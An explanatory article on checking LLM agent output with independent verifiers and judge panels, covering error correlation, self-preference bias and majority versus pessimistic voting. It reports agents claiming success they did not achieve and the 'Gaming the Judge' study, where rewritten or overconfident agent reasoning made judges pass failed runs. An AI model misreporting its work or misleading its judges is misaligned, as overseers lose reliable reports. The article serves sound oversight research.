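# Independent verifiers and judge panels for checking the output of LLM agents

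## What it means to check an agent's output

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to continue or answer text. An LLM agent is such a model running in a loop with tools that let it search files, run commands, edit code or browse the web. The model receives the result of each step before it picks the next one. When the run ends, the agent returns an output, such as a code change, a research report or an answer to a question, and somebody or something has to decide whether that output is any good.

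An agent's own account of its work is weak evidence that it completed the task. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of a run (the complete record of messages, tool calls and reasoning) from its outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. A flight-booking agent may say it has booked a flight even if the airline's database holds no reservation.

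An agent's report can be true even when its work is faulty, as an invented example shows. A web shop's refund function fails whenever the payment provider responds slowly, so the shop asks a coding agent to make refunds work despite these timeouts. The agent rewrites the function to retry, adds a test, and reports that refunds now work despite timeouts and that all tests pass. Both statements are true. But the new function adds the amount to the order's refund total before every attempt, so a timeout followed by a successful retry counts a $40 refund as $80. The agent also adds a button for restarting a stuck refund, but no code checks whether the person pressing it has permission to issue refunds. The test replaces the refund function with a stand-in that always returns "success" and checks only for that result, so it would pass even if the real function were empty.

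### Why checking became the slow step

In code review, a colleague reads each change before it is merged. Osmani (2026) points out in *Agentic Code Review* that a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it, so review happened to keep pace. Reviewers can no longer keep up now that agents write code.

The most detailed figures come from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), which uses differences in when firms adopted coding agents to estimate the effects of adoption. In the August version, covering 718 firms, agents raised lines of code by 30% and pull requests (proposed changes submitted for review) by 23%, with no statistically significant rise in finished work. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports the revised estimates from a November update, which used newer data from 655 firms: 35.7%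 more pull requests, a 56.1% longer wait from submission to approval, and 13.7% more resolved issues, a gain Chen and Stratton call borderline. The August estimates had ruled out any gain above 12%, so the claim that agents add nothing to finished work now looks too strong, though the amount of code still grew much more than the amount of finished work.

Other data show the same pattern. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers and found that AI tools raised coding activity by 180% and releases by 30%. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes per developer at Meta rose 51% in a year while the share reviewed within 24 hours fell. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that 50.2% of agents' pull requests received no review comments, compared with 37.9%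 of people's.

Many firms already have models do the checking too. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 47% said their organizations rely on coding agents to review the code those same agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company, which found no correlation between using AI review and having less trouble keeping up with the volume of pull requests. This suggests that adding a model reviewer is not enough by itself and that how the checking is arranged matters. It does not show that the tools are useless, because the developers with the worst backlogs may be the first to turn to AI review.

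### Three arrangements

A verifier is a model run or an ordinary program that looks for errors in one output and then passes it, rejects it or lists its findings, each of which is one alleged error. A verifier often starts in a fresh context, without seeing the conversation or reasoning that produced the output, partly because models tend to favor their own results when checking them. A judge is a model run that scores or ranks outputs, usually to choose among several. A panel is a group of verifiers or judges whose verdicts are combined.

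The simplest panel gives the same output and instruction to several runs of the same model, say five. Because runs vary, their verdicts or lists of findings may differ, so a rule has to combine them, perhaps by taking a majority vote or pooling the lists. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026), a guide to running many Claude agents at once, describes a variant that keeps launching new runs until they find nothing new. Suppose five runs each look for bugs in the refund change. If each has a one-in-three chance of noticing the double counting, at least one will probably catch it. Repetition helps much less with a blind spot, an error that a given verifier misses on nearly every run, such as a missing check on who may press the button.

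One can instead give each verifier the same output but different instructions, so that each looks for a particular kind of fault or checks in a particular way. One verifier traces what happens to the money when a call times out, another checks who can trigger each action, and a third breaks the code on purpose to see whether the tests fail. Their lists of faults overlap little, by design, so a majority vote would throw out the missing permission check, which only one verifier was looking for. The lists have to be pooled instead, often by a referee, a further model run that tests or merges the findings. Anthropic suggests this arrangement for long lists of coding rules, with one verifier per rule, followed by a skeptical agent to reduce groundless complaints.

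In the last arrangement, several agents attempt the same task in parallel, and a judge picks one of their attempts, called candidates. The judge may score each candidate separately or compare them two at a time, as in a knockout tournament. Either way, the judge only makes a choice, and the chosen candidate may still contain many errors that nobody has listed. If an agent succeeds on 75% of its attempts at a given task, the chance that at least one of three independent attempts is correct is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. A perfect judge would reach that figure, while a judge choosing at random would get 75%, the same as making one attempt without a judge. If all three agents leave out the permission check, even a perfect judge can only choose among three unsafe changes.

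A check can also fail to finish because the verifier crashes or runs out of its usage allowance. A poorly written script will then record the absence of findings as a pass. The opposite mistake is to count an unchecked claim as refuted. The research tool built into Anthropic's coding product avoids this by listing claims that its verifier agents could not check as unverified in the final report.

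All three arrangements multiply the cost of a task. Anthropic advises that most ordinary coding tasks do not need five reviewers, even though it earns money on every extra run.

### Counting what a check catches

Suppose a change contains ten real errors, and a verifier reports eight findings. Six of the findings identify different real errors, and two are false alarms. The verifier's recall, the share of real errors it found, is 6 out of 10, or 60%. Its precision, the share of its findings that are correct, is 6 out of 8, or 75%. When a check accepts or rejects whole candidates, precision means the share of accepted candidates that are correct.

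Neither number means much alone, because a verifier can get perfect recall by flagging every line, or perfect precision by reporting one obvious error and stopping. Recall is also much harder to measure than precision, because it requires knowing about all ten errors, including the four that the verifier missed. Experimenters get around this by planting errors themselves or by using old code whose bugs have since been found, but a team reviewing new work has no list of known errors to check against.

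Rare errors make the trade-off steeper. Meta uses a statistical model to score each change for the risk of causing a production incident. In an example from Adams and colleagues, the model is tuned to flag 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents, which is a recall of 60%. If, for illustration, one change in a thousand causes an incident, then 10,000 changes include ten dangerous ones. The model flags 1,000 changes and catches six of the ten, for a precision of 0.6%. This is sensible if a flag only sends the change to a human reviewer who would otherwise have had to read all 10,000, but it would be unworkable if each flag blocked a release.

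### Running the work and reading it

Some checks are programs. A test runs the code and compares the result with an expected value, and a proof checker applies fixed logical rules to every line of a formal proof. Other checks have a model read the output and judge it. Anthropic describes the tradeoffs between the two. Checks written as code are fast, cheap and reproducible, but they reject valid answers that take a form their writer did not expect. In one benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking problem because it had found a loophole in the booking policy that served the customer better than the expected solution. Checks by a model can handle open-ended work, but they vary from run to run, cost more, and need calibration against human graders.

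It is mostly right to trust execution over opinion, but execution checks only what somebody wrote down. The web shop's tests do pass, and a proof checker will accept a flawless formal proof of the wrong theorem.

A verifier can also combine the two. If it suspects the retry logic, it can write a short script with a fake payment provider that times out once, run it, and look at the refund total. The $80 total is then a result that anyone can reproduce by running the script again, whereas the suspicion was only a model's opinion. Research reports offer fewer chances to do this. A program can confirm that a quoted sentence appears in the cited source, but someone has to read the source to judge whether it supports the conclusion drawn from it, and a panel of models making that judgment relies mostly on opinion.

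Meta's system for approving changes without a human reviewer applies both kinds of check in sequence. A change must first pass fixed rules and the risk score. A model then reads it and must assign every part of it to a category known to be safe, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Automated validation follows. Adams and colleagues report that changes reviewed this way cause production incidents at one fiftieth of the rate of other changes. The checking should not be credited with all of that difference, since the system admits only low-risk changes in the first place.

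### Two meanings of "independent"

People who recommend a second check usually want it to be independent, a word with two meanings that are easy to confuse. In one sense, a checker is independent if it works apart from the author. Large engineering projects hire outside teams for this kind of "independent verification and validation". The National Academies describe such independence as freedom to operate without interference, and call it the most misunderstood feature of the practice. NASA divides it into technical, managerial and financial independence. A model verifier in a fresh context is independent in a similar way, because the author's reasoning cannot mislead it.

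In the other, statistical sense, two checkers are independent if their errors are unrelated. If two verifiers each miss 40% of real errors and their misses are unrelated, both will miss a given error 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time, so the pair has a recall of 84%. If they always miss the same errors, the pair still misses 40%, and the second verifier adds cost without catching any more errors. Error correlation measures where a pair lies between these cases, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones.

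Working separately does not guarantee independent errors. Software engineers learned this in the 1980s from N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program from the same specification, all the versions run side by side, and the majority answer is used. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested the scheme's assumption that programs "developed independently will fail independently" and found that it did not hold. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) later examined 27 versions written at two universities and described versions that were extremely reliable individually but failed together on far more inputs than expected. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes such joint failures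 to programmers who read an ambiguous specification the same way, chose similar designs and reasoned alike.

Coding agents are no better in this respect. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) tested 48 agent-written versions of a program and found 429 cases of versions failing together. Unrelated errors would have produced about 115. Versions still tended to fail together when they were written in different languages or by different agents, and the faults repeatedly traced back to a few weak spots in the specification. Majority voting still cut the average number of failures considerably, but by less than the multiplication above would imply.

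Verifiers and judges do a different job from those programs, but there is little reason to expect their errors to be more independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that one panel of nine models provided the equivalent of only about two independent votes. The refund change shows how checkers can make the same mistake without any contact. Suppose two verifiers in separate fresh contexts each receive the code and the shop's original request, which asks for refunds that survive timeouts but doesn't say who may issue them. Both may check the retry logic carefully and catch the double counting, yet approve the refund button without checking who can use it.

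## Separating the verifier from the author

Whoever sets up a verifier decides what it sees, what it may run and what it must return. For the web shop's refund change, it would be sensible to give the verifier the shop's request, the code change, a copy of the whole repository and a rubric (a list of points to check). It would not see the author's conversation, reasoning or closing report that refunds now work. The verifier could run whatever it needed in a sandbox, a sealed-off copy of the system where a mistaken refund costs nobody money. It would have to cite a line of code for each finding and, where possible, give a command that reproduces the fault.

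### What goes into the package

A verifier without enough context has to guess. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026) tested models on comparing an agent's patch (a proposed code change) with a known correct one. Some setups supplied only the problem statement and the patches, while others added every changed file in full. When models lacked the source code of an outside library, they guessed what its functions did from their names. They also found real differences between patches but wrongly dismissed them as harmless. In the benchmark *VerifierBench* (2026), agents write verifier programs, and those that check code receive both the patch and a copy of the repository.

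A verifier needs the original request to tell whether the author solved the right problem, but the request can also pull the verifier towards the author's reading of it. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, used Claude Opus 4.6 to review 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Fresh sessions that received only the finished piece had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 28.6%, against 23.8% for fresh sessions that also received the prompt behind it. The difference falls just short of statistical significance, and many of the planted errors, such as a business-day counter that included Saturdays, could be spotted without knowing the request. This evidence is too weak to justify withholding the request from a verifier that must decide whether refunds now work as the shop asked.

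*Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework* (2026) describes RETRACE, a method in which a model reads a patch without the bug report and works out what problem the patch seems to solve. The model then compares this reconstruction with an explicit rationale for the repair and uses any mismatch to guide a revision. On a benchmark of real bug reports, RETRACE solved more problems than ordinary self-review with a comparable amount of computation, even though it ran no tests.

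The verifier's report matters as much as its input. Song's review prompt instructs the verifier to give each error's location, description, type and severity, with a suggested fix. A person can then look up the line, but the report does not show that the error is real. In *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, Gao (2026) records more for checks that run code: which version of the code ran, which check ran on it, how far the check got, which operation it exercised and what result it produced. In one of Gao's experiments, an agent's edit broke a function that the test program needed to start, so neither of the two requested tests began. The agent still reported a fix. Attaching a record like Gao's to the verdict would have shown that the tests had not started.

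### Why authors miss their own errors

An agent that misunderstands a task tends to build the same misunderstanding into its tests. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, measured this on finite element code, which engineers use to simulate how structures bend and vibrate. In 28.5% of the 249 runs where an agent finished its own checks and submitted wrong code, its tests shared an error with the code. Poor test coverage was more common, at 73.1%.

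Hamdi and colleagues then gave the coding and the testing to separate agents. This setup succeeded on all three attempts 88.8% of the time, while no single-agent setup exceeded 78.8%. The trial was exploratory and covered only 17 tasks, and a second agent adds model calls, so the separation may not explain the whole difference.

In an earlier study, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues tested whether models could correct plain answers. They had GPT-4 solve grade-school math problems, review its solutions and answer again. Accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. When they used the answer key to stop GPT-4 from revising correct answers, accuracy rose to 97.5%. So GPT-4 could fix some wrong answers, but it could not reliably tell which answers were wrong.

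Newer models have less of this weakness. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same mistake, such as "1 + 1 = 3", either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. Fourteen models without a separate reasoning phase recovered from the mistake 64.5% less often, on average, when it was in their own answer than when it was in the user's message. The gap nearly vanished in reasoning models, which write out long trains of thought before answering. Tsui attributes the difference to training data, because ordinary training examples almost never show a writer correcting a mistake, while those used for reasoning models contain many such corrections. Adding "Wait" after the mistake removed 89.3% of the gap in the models without reasoning.

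Reasoning has not eliminated lenient grading, however. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) studied ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The models rated patches either in a fresh context or in a conversation where the patch appeared as the model's own work. In a fresh context, the chance that a randomly chosen working patch was rated higher than a randomly chosen broken one was 0.99. It fell to 0.92 when the model rated the patch in the next turn of the conversation, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in a single response. Most of the drop came from broken patches receiving higher ratings.

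The size of the reasoning budget made no consistent difference. Naming the model as the patch's author in a fresh context typically moved ratings by less than half a point out of ten. The problem comes from the shared conversation, and starting a new one is an easy way to avoid it.

Song's results suggest a smaller benefit. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6%, clearly better than a second review in the original session (21.7%) but not clearly better than a first review there (27.1%). The paper's first version reported a clear advantage over both. Song withdrew the claim about first reviews after finding that this advantage depended on one run and that another run's records could not be verified. The comparison is also harder to interpret because the fresh sessions wrote their reviews in English and the original sessions wrote theirs in Korean. Even the fresh sessions found only about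 27% of the planted errors.

A verifier with a fresh context may also favor text written by its own model, because this bias depends on the text itself. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 compared news summaries without being told who wrote them. The models disproportionately favored their own summaries over those by people and other models. GPT-4 could identify its own 73.5% of the time. As the researchers trained models to recognize their own writing better, the models' preference for it also grew.

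Later measurements of self-preference vary widely. *UDA* (2025) found that models' ratings of their own answers ranged from 38% too low to 90% too high relative to other judges. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found some self-preference in every image-reading model it tested, relatively strong in Gemini 2.5 Pro and low in GPT-4o. A model may also rate its own work highly because the work is better, and *Play Favorites* (2025) warns against measuring self-preference without an outside measure of quality, such as human scores. The bias matters most when a judge chooses between its own model's work and another's.

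### Hiding the author's reasoning

A fresh context offers less protection if it includes the author's reasoning. Many systems for evaluating agents include it, on the theory that it helps a judge follow what happened. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested how far this reasoning can mislead a judge. The experimenters collected 800 records of agents doing web tasks, each with screenshots, actions and written reasoning. A model then rewrote only the reasoning, so that any change in the verdict had to come from the new wording. Nine models judged whether each run succeeded.

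In one case, an agent had to book a hot-spring package starting on March 30 but clicked March 31. Its reasoning was then rewritten to claim that it had selected March 30 and that the system had confirmed the date. Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the judge, correctly failed the original run but passed the rewritten one, even though the record still showed the click on March 31.

Rewrites that invented progress had the largest effect. With GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V as judges, they raised the false positive rate (the share of failed runs that a judge accepts) by 20 to 30 percentage points. The "up to 90%" increase in the paper's abstract is relative and means that GPT-4o's rate nearly doubled. The rates for Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini rose less, but still by almost 8 points when the rewritten reasoning attributed problems to website faults that did not exist. Rewrites that only made the reasoning sound more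 competent typically added 5 to 10 points.

This effect also occurs when nobody rewrites the record afterwards. The experimenters ran two versions of one agent on 50 web tasks, telling one to report problems plainly and the other to sound confident and play problems down. The two succeeded about equally often, but the judges overestimated the confident one's success rate by 20 to 23 points.

Warning the judge not to trust the agent's reasoning cut the effect of invented progress from 27 points to 18 on GPT-4o and from 7.5 to 3 on Claude Sonnet 4. Removing the reasoning altogether leaves nothing to rewrite, but the share of successful runs that o4-mini recognized was then about 13 points lower than when it saw the original, honest reasoning, probably because a bare series of clicks is hard to interpret.

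The judges in this experiment are old, and newer ones may be harder to fool. Hiding the reasoning should also do less harm in code review, where the verifier can read the whole change and run it. For web tasks, it is probably better to give the verifier access to the final state of the site, so that it can look up the booked date.

### Running code and opening sources

Giving the verifier direct access to an application's state can make grading much more accurate. *OpenComputer* (2026) tested this on 120 runs of agents that operate desktop software. A program that read the exact state of the application agreed with human graders on 113 runs, while a model that read the agent's record and screenshots agreed on 95. Screenshots can hide errors, such as a wrong value in a cell of a spreadsheet that looks right.

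Running checks helps less when the agent that wrote the solution chooses them. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten agents on command-line tasks. They reconstructed and graded each agent's first complete solution, then compared the grade with the result of the agent's own checks. The agents checked their work in 99.5% of cases. When a check turned up an error, the solution was wrong 93% of the time. But the checks caught only 61% of wrong solutions, and only 52% of the solutions that passed were correct. Stronger models had the same problem. GPT-5.5's first solutions were correct 49% of the time, and those that passed its own checks were correct 64% of the time. A failed check is therefore strong evidence of an error, but passing the agent's own checks is much weaker evidence that a solution is correct.

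*How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, 2026) covers which tests give a pass more weight. It is an account from the Anthropic team whose coding agent writes and reviews about 90% of the team's own code. Osmani reports that a separate grader with a rubric raised success by up to 10 points in internal tests on generating structured files. That figure is a vendor's best case, but the advice on tests is concrete enough to try on the refund change.

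Osmani's first choice is the end-to-end test, which uses the running system as a user would. Here it would request a refund, make the payment provider time out once and find the double counting on the order. Osmani calls end-to-end tests difficult to fool because the whole feature either works or doesn't, but this holds only for the steps the test performs. For example, a test that logs in as a manager and presses the refund button will pass whether or not the code checks permissions.

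A property test starts from a statement that should always hold, and a program then generates thousands of inputs to find a counterexample. The property "an order's refund total never exceeds what the customer paid" would fail when the program generated a full refund with a timeout. The generated inputs are not shaped by the author's habits, which Osmani counts as a strength. Somebody still has to choose the property, and an author that never thought about permissions will not write "only authorized staff can issue refunds".

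Differential tests run the old and new systems on the same inputs and compare the results. They suit migrations, where behavior should stay the same, but would work poorly here. The two refund functions give the same results whenever the provider responds promptly. They differ after a timeout, but the old function was broken in that case, so its result can't be used as the correct answer.

A patch can pass even an official test written by people for the wrong reason, as a case from Gao shows. Programs often hold output back for a while, and a function called "flush" sends it out at once. In Django, a framework for building websites, one such function did nothing. A model's patch made every write flush automatically but didn't fix the flush function. The official test wrote some text, called flush, wrote more text and then checked whether any flush had happened. The writes had caused one,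 so the patch passed. When Gao cleared the record of earlier flushes just before the explicit call, the patch failed. The patch also crashed on output objects without a flush function, which the old code had handled. A verifier that read the patch alongside the bug report would have had a good chance of noticing that the function still did nothing.

Opening the sources of a research report is the closest equivalent to running code. Song had the *Cross-Context Review* paper itself reviewed in fresh sessions. The first review found 15 errors, including figures in the abstract that contradicted the tables. A later session that concentrated on the references found invented or incorrect author names in 7 of the 15 entries, none of which the first review had questioned. A model can compare an abstract with a table by reading the paper alone, but detecting an invented co-author requires looking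 up the cited work.

### What a fresh context leaves in place

A new conversation removes the assumptions that the author picked up while working, but it does not add knowledge or change what the model tends to overlook. When Tsui presented models with errors they had made themselves as if somebody else had written the text, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Some of the remaining errors probably reflect missing knowledge, which no change of context can supply.

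Separate reviewers can be overconfident too. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) had agents estimate a coding agent's chance of success before and after the work. GPT-5.2 Codex succeeded on 35% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 on 27% and Gemini 3 Pro on 22%. All three overestimated their success, even when the reviewing agent had adversarial instructions.

The missing permission check on the refund button can go unnoticed despite all these precautions. If the author left it out because its model rarely adds permission checks unless the request mentions them, a new run of that model will probably miss the gap too. A rubric item on who can trigger each action would help, but only if someone thinks to add it.

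## Repeating the same check

Running the same verifier again can catch errors that it missed by chance, but rarely those that it consistently misses. A short calculation shows how quickly additional runs stop helping.

### A separate chance for each error

One run of the verifier catches error i in an output with probability p_i. All k runs miss the error with probability (1 − p_i)^k, so at least one catches it with probability 1 − (1 − p_i)^k. Summing this last probability over all the errors gives the average number that k pooled runs catch. In the refund change, suppose a run has a one-in-three chance of detecting the double counting and a 2% chance of detecting that anyone can press the refund button. Five pooled runs will then catch the double counting 87% of the time and the button error just under 10% of the time.

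In a hypothetical example, an output has 100 errors. The verifier nearly always catches 40 of them, catches another 20 half the time, and consistently misses the remaining 40.

| Errors | Chance per run | One run | Three runs, pooled | Ten runs, pooled | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.9 | 36.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 38.9 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 10.0 | 17.5 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| 40 | 0.02 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 7.3 | 0.05 |
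| **All 100** | | **47** | **60** | **67** | **49** |

The second and third runs together catch 13 more errors, and the next seven runs catch only seven or eight more. After ten runs, nearly all of the 33 errors still missed are blind spots. Catching even half of the 40 blind spots would take 35 runs.

Someone who knew only that one run finds 47 of the 100 errors might assume that each error has a 47% chance of being caught and predict 85 catches after three runs, but the true figure is 60. This assumption always overestimates the catches from repeated runs when some errors are harder to find than others, because the curve 1 − (1 − p)^k flattens as p rises.

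*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows the same gap in real data, though for solving problems rather than checking solutions. Llama 3 8B solves 128 competition mathematics problems with an average success rate of 27% per attempt. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would produce at least one correct solution for 96% of them. The figure calculated from the measured solve rates is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

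The runs in the invented example have no contact with each other, but they mostly miss the same errors. The error correlation between two runs equals the variance of the p_i divided by m(1 − m), where m is the average of the p_i. The correlation is 0.62 in this example. It would be 0 if every error had the same chance of being caught, and 1 if the verifier caught some errors on every run and never caught the rest.

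The example also casts doubt on Anthropic's variant of launching new runs until they find nothing new. After ten runs, 33 errors remain, but the eleventh run has about an even chance of finding none of them. An empty run shows that the verifier has little left to find, but the output may still contain many errors.

### What a majority vote does

A majority vote keeps a finding only if most runs report it. With three runs, it finds 49 of the 100 errors, barely more than a single run does. The vote raises an error's chance of being reported from 0.9 to 0.97, leaves a chance of 0.5 unchanged, and lowers a chance of 0.02 to about 0.001.

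In return, the vote removes occasional false alarms, which accumulate when runs are pooled. Suppose the verifier could make any of 200 groundless complaints, each with a 5% chance per run. On average, one run produces 10 false alarms, three pooled runs produce 29, and ten produce 80. Precision falls from 82% to 68% and then to 46%. A majority vote over three runs leaves only one or two false alarms, and precision is 97%. But the vote won't remove a groundless complaint that the verifier makes on most runs.

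Iyengar works out when majority voting lowers the precision of a verifier that accepts or rejects whole candidates. Let T_k be the chance that a majority of k calls accepts a correct candidate, and F_k the chance that it accepts a wrong one. With many candidates to choose from, k calls give lower precision than one call exactly when F_k/F_1 > T_k/T_1, meaning that voting multiplies the chance of accepting a wrong candidate by more than it multiplies the chance of accepting a correct one.

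In Iyengar's tests, repeating the check helped on one benchmark and made little difference on another. Each call used the published verdict of one of eight judge models, drawn at random, so repeated calls could go to different judges. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, going from one call to a majority vote of nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. The increase for wrong answers was slightly larger in proportion, and the share of problems with a correct final choice hardly changed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter, and the share of correct final choices rose by 4.8 points when the judges had 64 candidates per question. Voting helped less on MATH-500 because many of the wrong answers there fool most of the judges, so a majority vote makes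 them more likely to be accepted.

*Beyond the Answer Key* (2026), which tests how well models check mathematical solutions step by step, reports a much larger drop. When GPT-OSS 20B voted over several samples, its score on one question about altered solutions fell from 76.3% to 32.0%. The paper attributes this to voting reinforcing a wrong rule of thumb. That does happen, but it can't explain such a large fall if the scores are simple shares of correct verdicts. Voting only hurts on items that the model gets right less than half the time. With an average of 76.3%, the model must get more than half of the items right more often than not, so voting should have left the score above 50%. Something else, perhaps the sampling settings, probably differed between the two measurements.

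### Temperature and judges that contradict themselves

Runs can differ because the program running a language model can pick each token (a word or piece of a word) at random. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and a setting called temperature controls how the program picks one. At temperature 1, the program draws a token at random according to those probabilities. Lower temperatures favor the most likely tokens, and at 0 the program always picks the most likely one.

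Temperature 0 therefore pushes every p_i towards 0 or 1. Each error in the middle group becomes either a sure catch or a new blind spot, so the runs agree and pooling them wastes money. At temperature 1, repeating the check can still catch more errors in the middle group. Neither setting helps much with the original blind spots, since random sampling rarely produces a line of reasoning to which the model assigns a very low probability. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* also found that different models' errors overlapped about as much at one tested temperature as at the other.

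Several experiments have measured how often judges contradict themselves. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) had three open models judge the same texts three times with unchanged settings. It measured agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. A common standard is 0.8. In deciding whether a summary fits its source, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.33 against itself, a DeepSeek-R1 model 0.63 and Qwen3-32B 0.79. Choosing the better of two conversations was harder, and even Qwen3, the steadiest of the three, gave the same verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases.

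Taking the majority verdict of the three runs improved accuracy on the summaries by only 1.2 to 2.5 points. Llama's verdicts were the least consistent, yet voting raised its accuracy only from 59.1% to 61.4%, where guessing would give 50%. Three votes evidently can't correct most of its errors. Turning sampling off made each judge consistent but 0.2 to 0.7 points less accurate.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) repeated each judgment far more often. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict for their pair. Hardly any pair was close to that average. The rate was 2.9% for about half of the pairs and 23.6% for the other half. The chances were spread unevenly, as in the 100-error example.

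At temperature 0 the flip rate fell to 2.8% for one model and 7.9% for the other, though the verdicts on one pair still split evenly. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to small numerical differences on the provider's servers, but answer order could also be a cause. The experiment shuffled which answer came first, so a judge that always prefers the first answer would produce an even split.

Yagubyan also calculated how many votes it takes to get a stable verdict. Eleven votes reproduced the 50-vote majority 95% of the time on average, but for the unstable half of the pairs, even 50 votes were not always enough. These figures don't measure whether the verdict is correct.

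*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found that some judges were consistent but biased toward one answer position. The study tested 21 models at temperature 0, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and showed them each pair of answers in both orders. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored above 0.95 for agreement with themselves, but favored one position in about 69% and 63% of comparisons, respectively. An unbiased judge would do so in 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 had almost no such bias. Repeating the check in the same order would only repeat the bias, but swapping the answers once can expose it.

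Numerical scores have similar problems. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), 12 judge models rated the same responses ten times. The ratings varied from run to run and clustered near the top of the scale.

### Fifty checks for each of 200 solutions

Repeating a check can help a lot when the aim is to rank candidates. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, write 200 solutions to each problem and check each one 50 times. In each check, the model rewrote the solution as a theorem with lemmas and proofs, searched it for errors, and answered yes or no on whether the final answer was correct. They chose the solution with the largest share of yes verdicts, or compared the leaders further if their shares were close.

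On 15 problems from the AIME, a difficult American school competition, a single attempt solved one. Taking the most common answer among the 200 attempts solved four, and using repeated checks to choose an answer solved eight. On 140 reasoning puzzles, the three methods solved 63, 75 and 97. Each figure comes from a single run because the experiment was expensive.

On one AIME problem, 124 of the 200 solutions gave the wrong answer 1, and only one gave the correct answer, 601. The correct solution passed 98% of its checks, while the best wrong one passed 76%. A single check could easily have missed this difference, since a solution that scores 76% passes about three checks in four. Over 50 checks, chance typically moves such a score by about six points, so a 22-point gap is much larger than chance would usually produce. A majority vote on each solution would have hidden the gap, because both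 solutions passed more than half of their checks.

Scores are much less useful when all the leading solutions pass nearly every check. On 500 MATH problems, the top three scores averaged almost 90%, and choosing by score alone solved 457 problems, fewer than the 460 solved by taking the most common answer. Zhao and colleagues then had the model compare top solutions with similar scores in pairs, find where they diverged, and decide which was right at that point. This raised the total to 467. The model repeated each comparison 100 times, but the improvement came from changing the question it was asked.

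Among problems with at least one correct solution, accuracy rose as the pool of solutions grew, even though a larger pool could give the verifier more chances to pick a wrong one. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a larger pool is more likely to contain a correct solution that is also rigorous and clearly written. In terms of the model, such a solution has an unusually high chance of passing each check.

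The full procedure uses about 130 million tokens per question, which cost around $650 at the time. Dropping weak solutions after ten checks reduced this to $200. Using the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash as the verifier brought it down to $12, and the method still solved seven of the 15 AIME problems.

A majority vote does little for a weak verifier. In the same paper, Zhao and colleagues had other models check difficult cases left over from their experiments, either once or by a majority vote of five checks. GPT-4o recognized 31.0% of the wrong solutions with one check and 30.0% with five. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 22.5% to 17.5%, while o1-preview, which was already right more than half the time with one check, rose from 68.8% to 79.4%. If a verifier misses an error in most runs, requiring a majority of runs to report it makes the error less likely to be caught than with a single check.

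### Rejecting a proof on one report

The opposite rule is to reject an output as soon as any run reports a serious error. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested this rule, which they call pessimistic verification, on 300 graded solutions to Olympiad-level problems. Their main measure, balanced F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of flawed proofs rejected and the share of sound proofs accepted. Twelve checks raised it from 0.78 to 0.87 with GPT-5-mini as the verifier, and from 0.52 to 0.77 with the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B. Majority voting barely changed the results.

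The model accounts for the improvement. If each check has a 20% chance of catching a flawed proof, the proof gets past one check 80% of the time, but past twelve checks only 7% of the time. If the chance is 2%, the proof still gets past all twelve 78% of the time.

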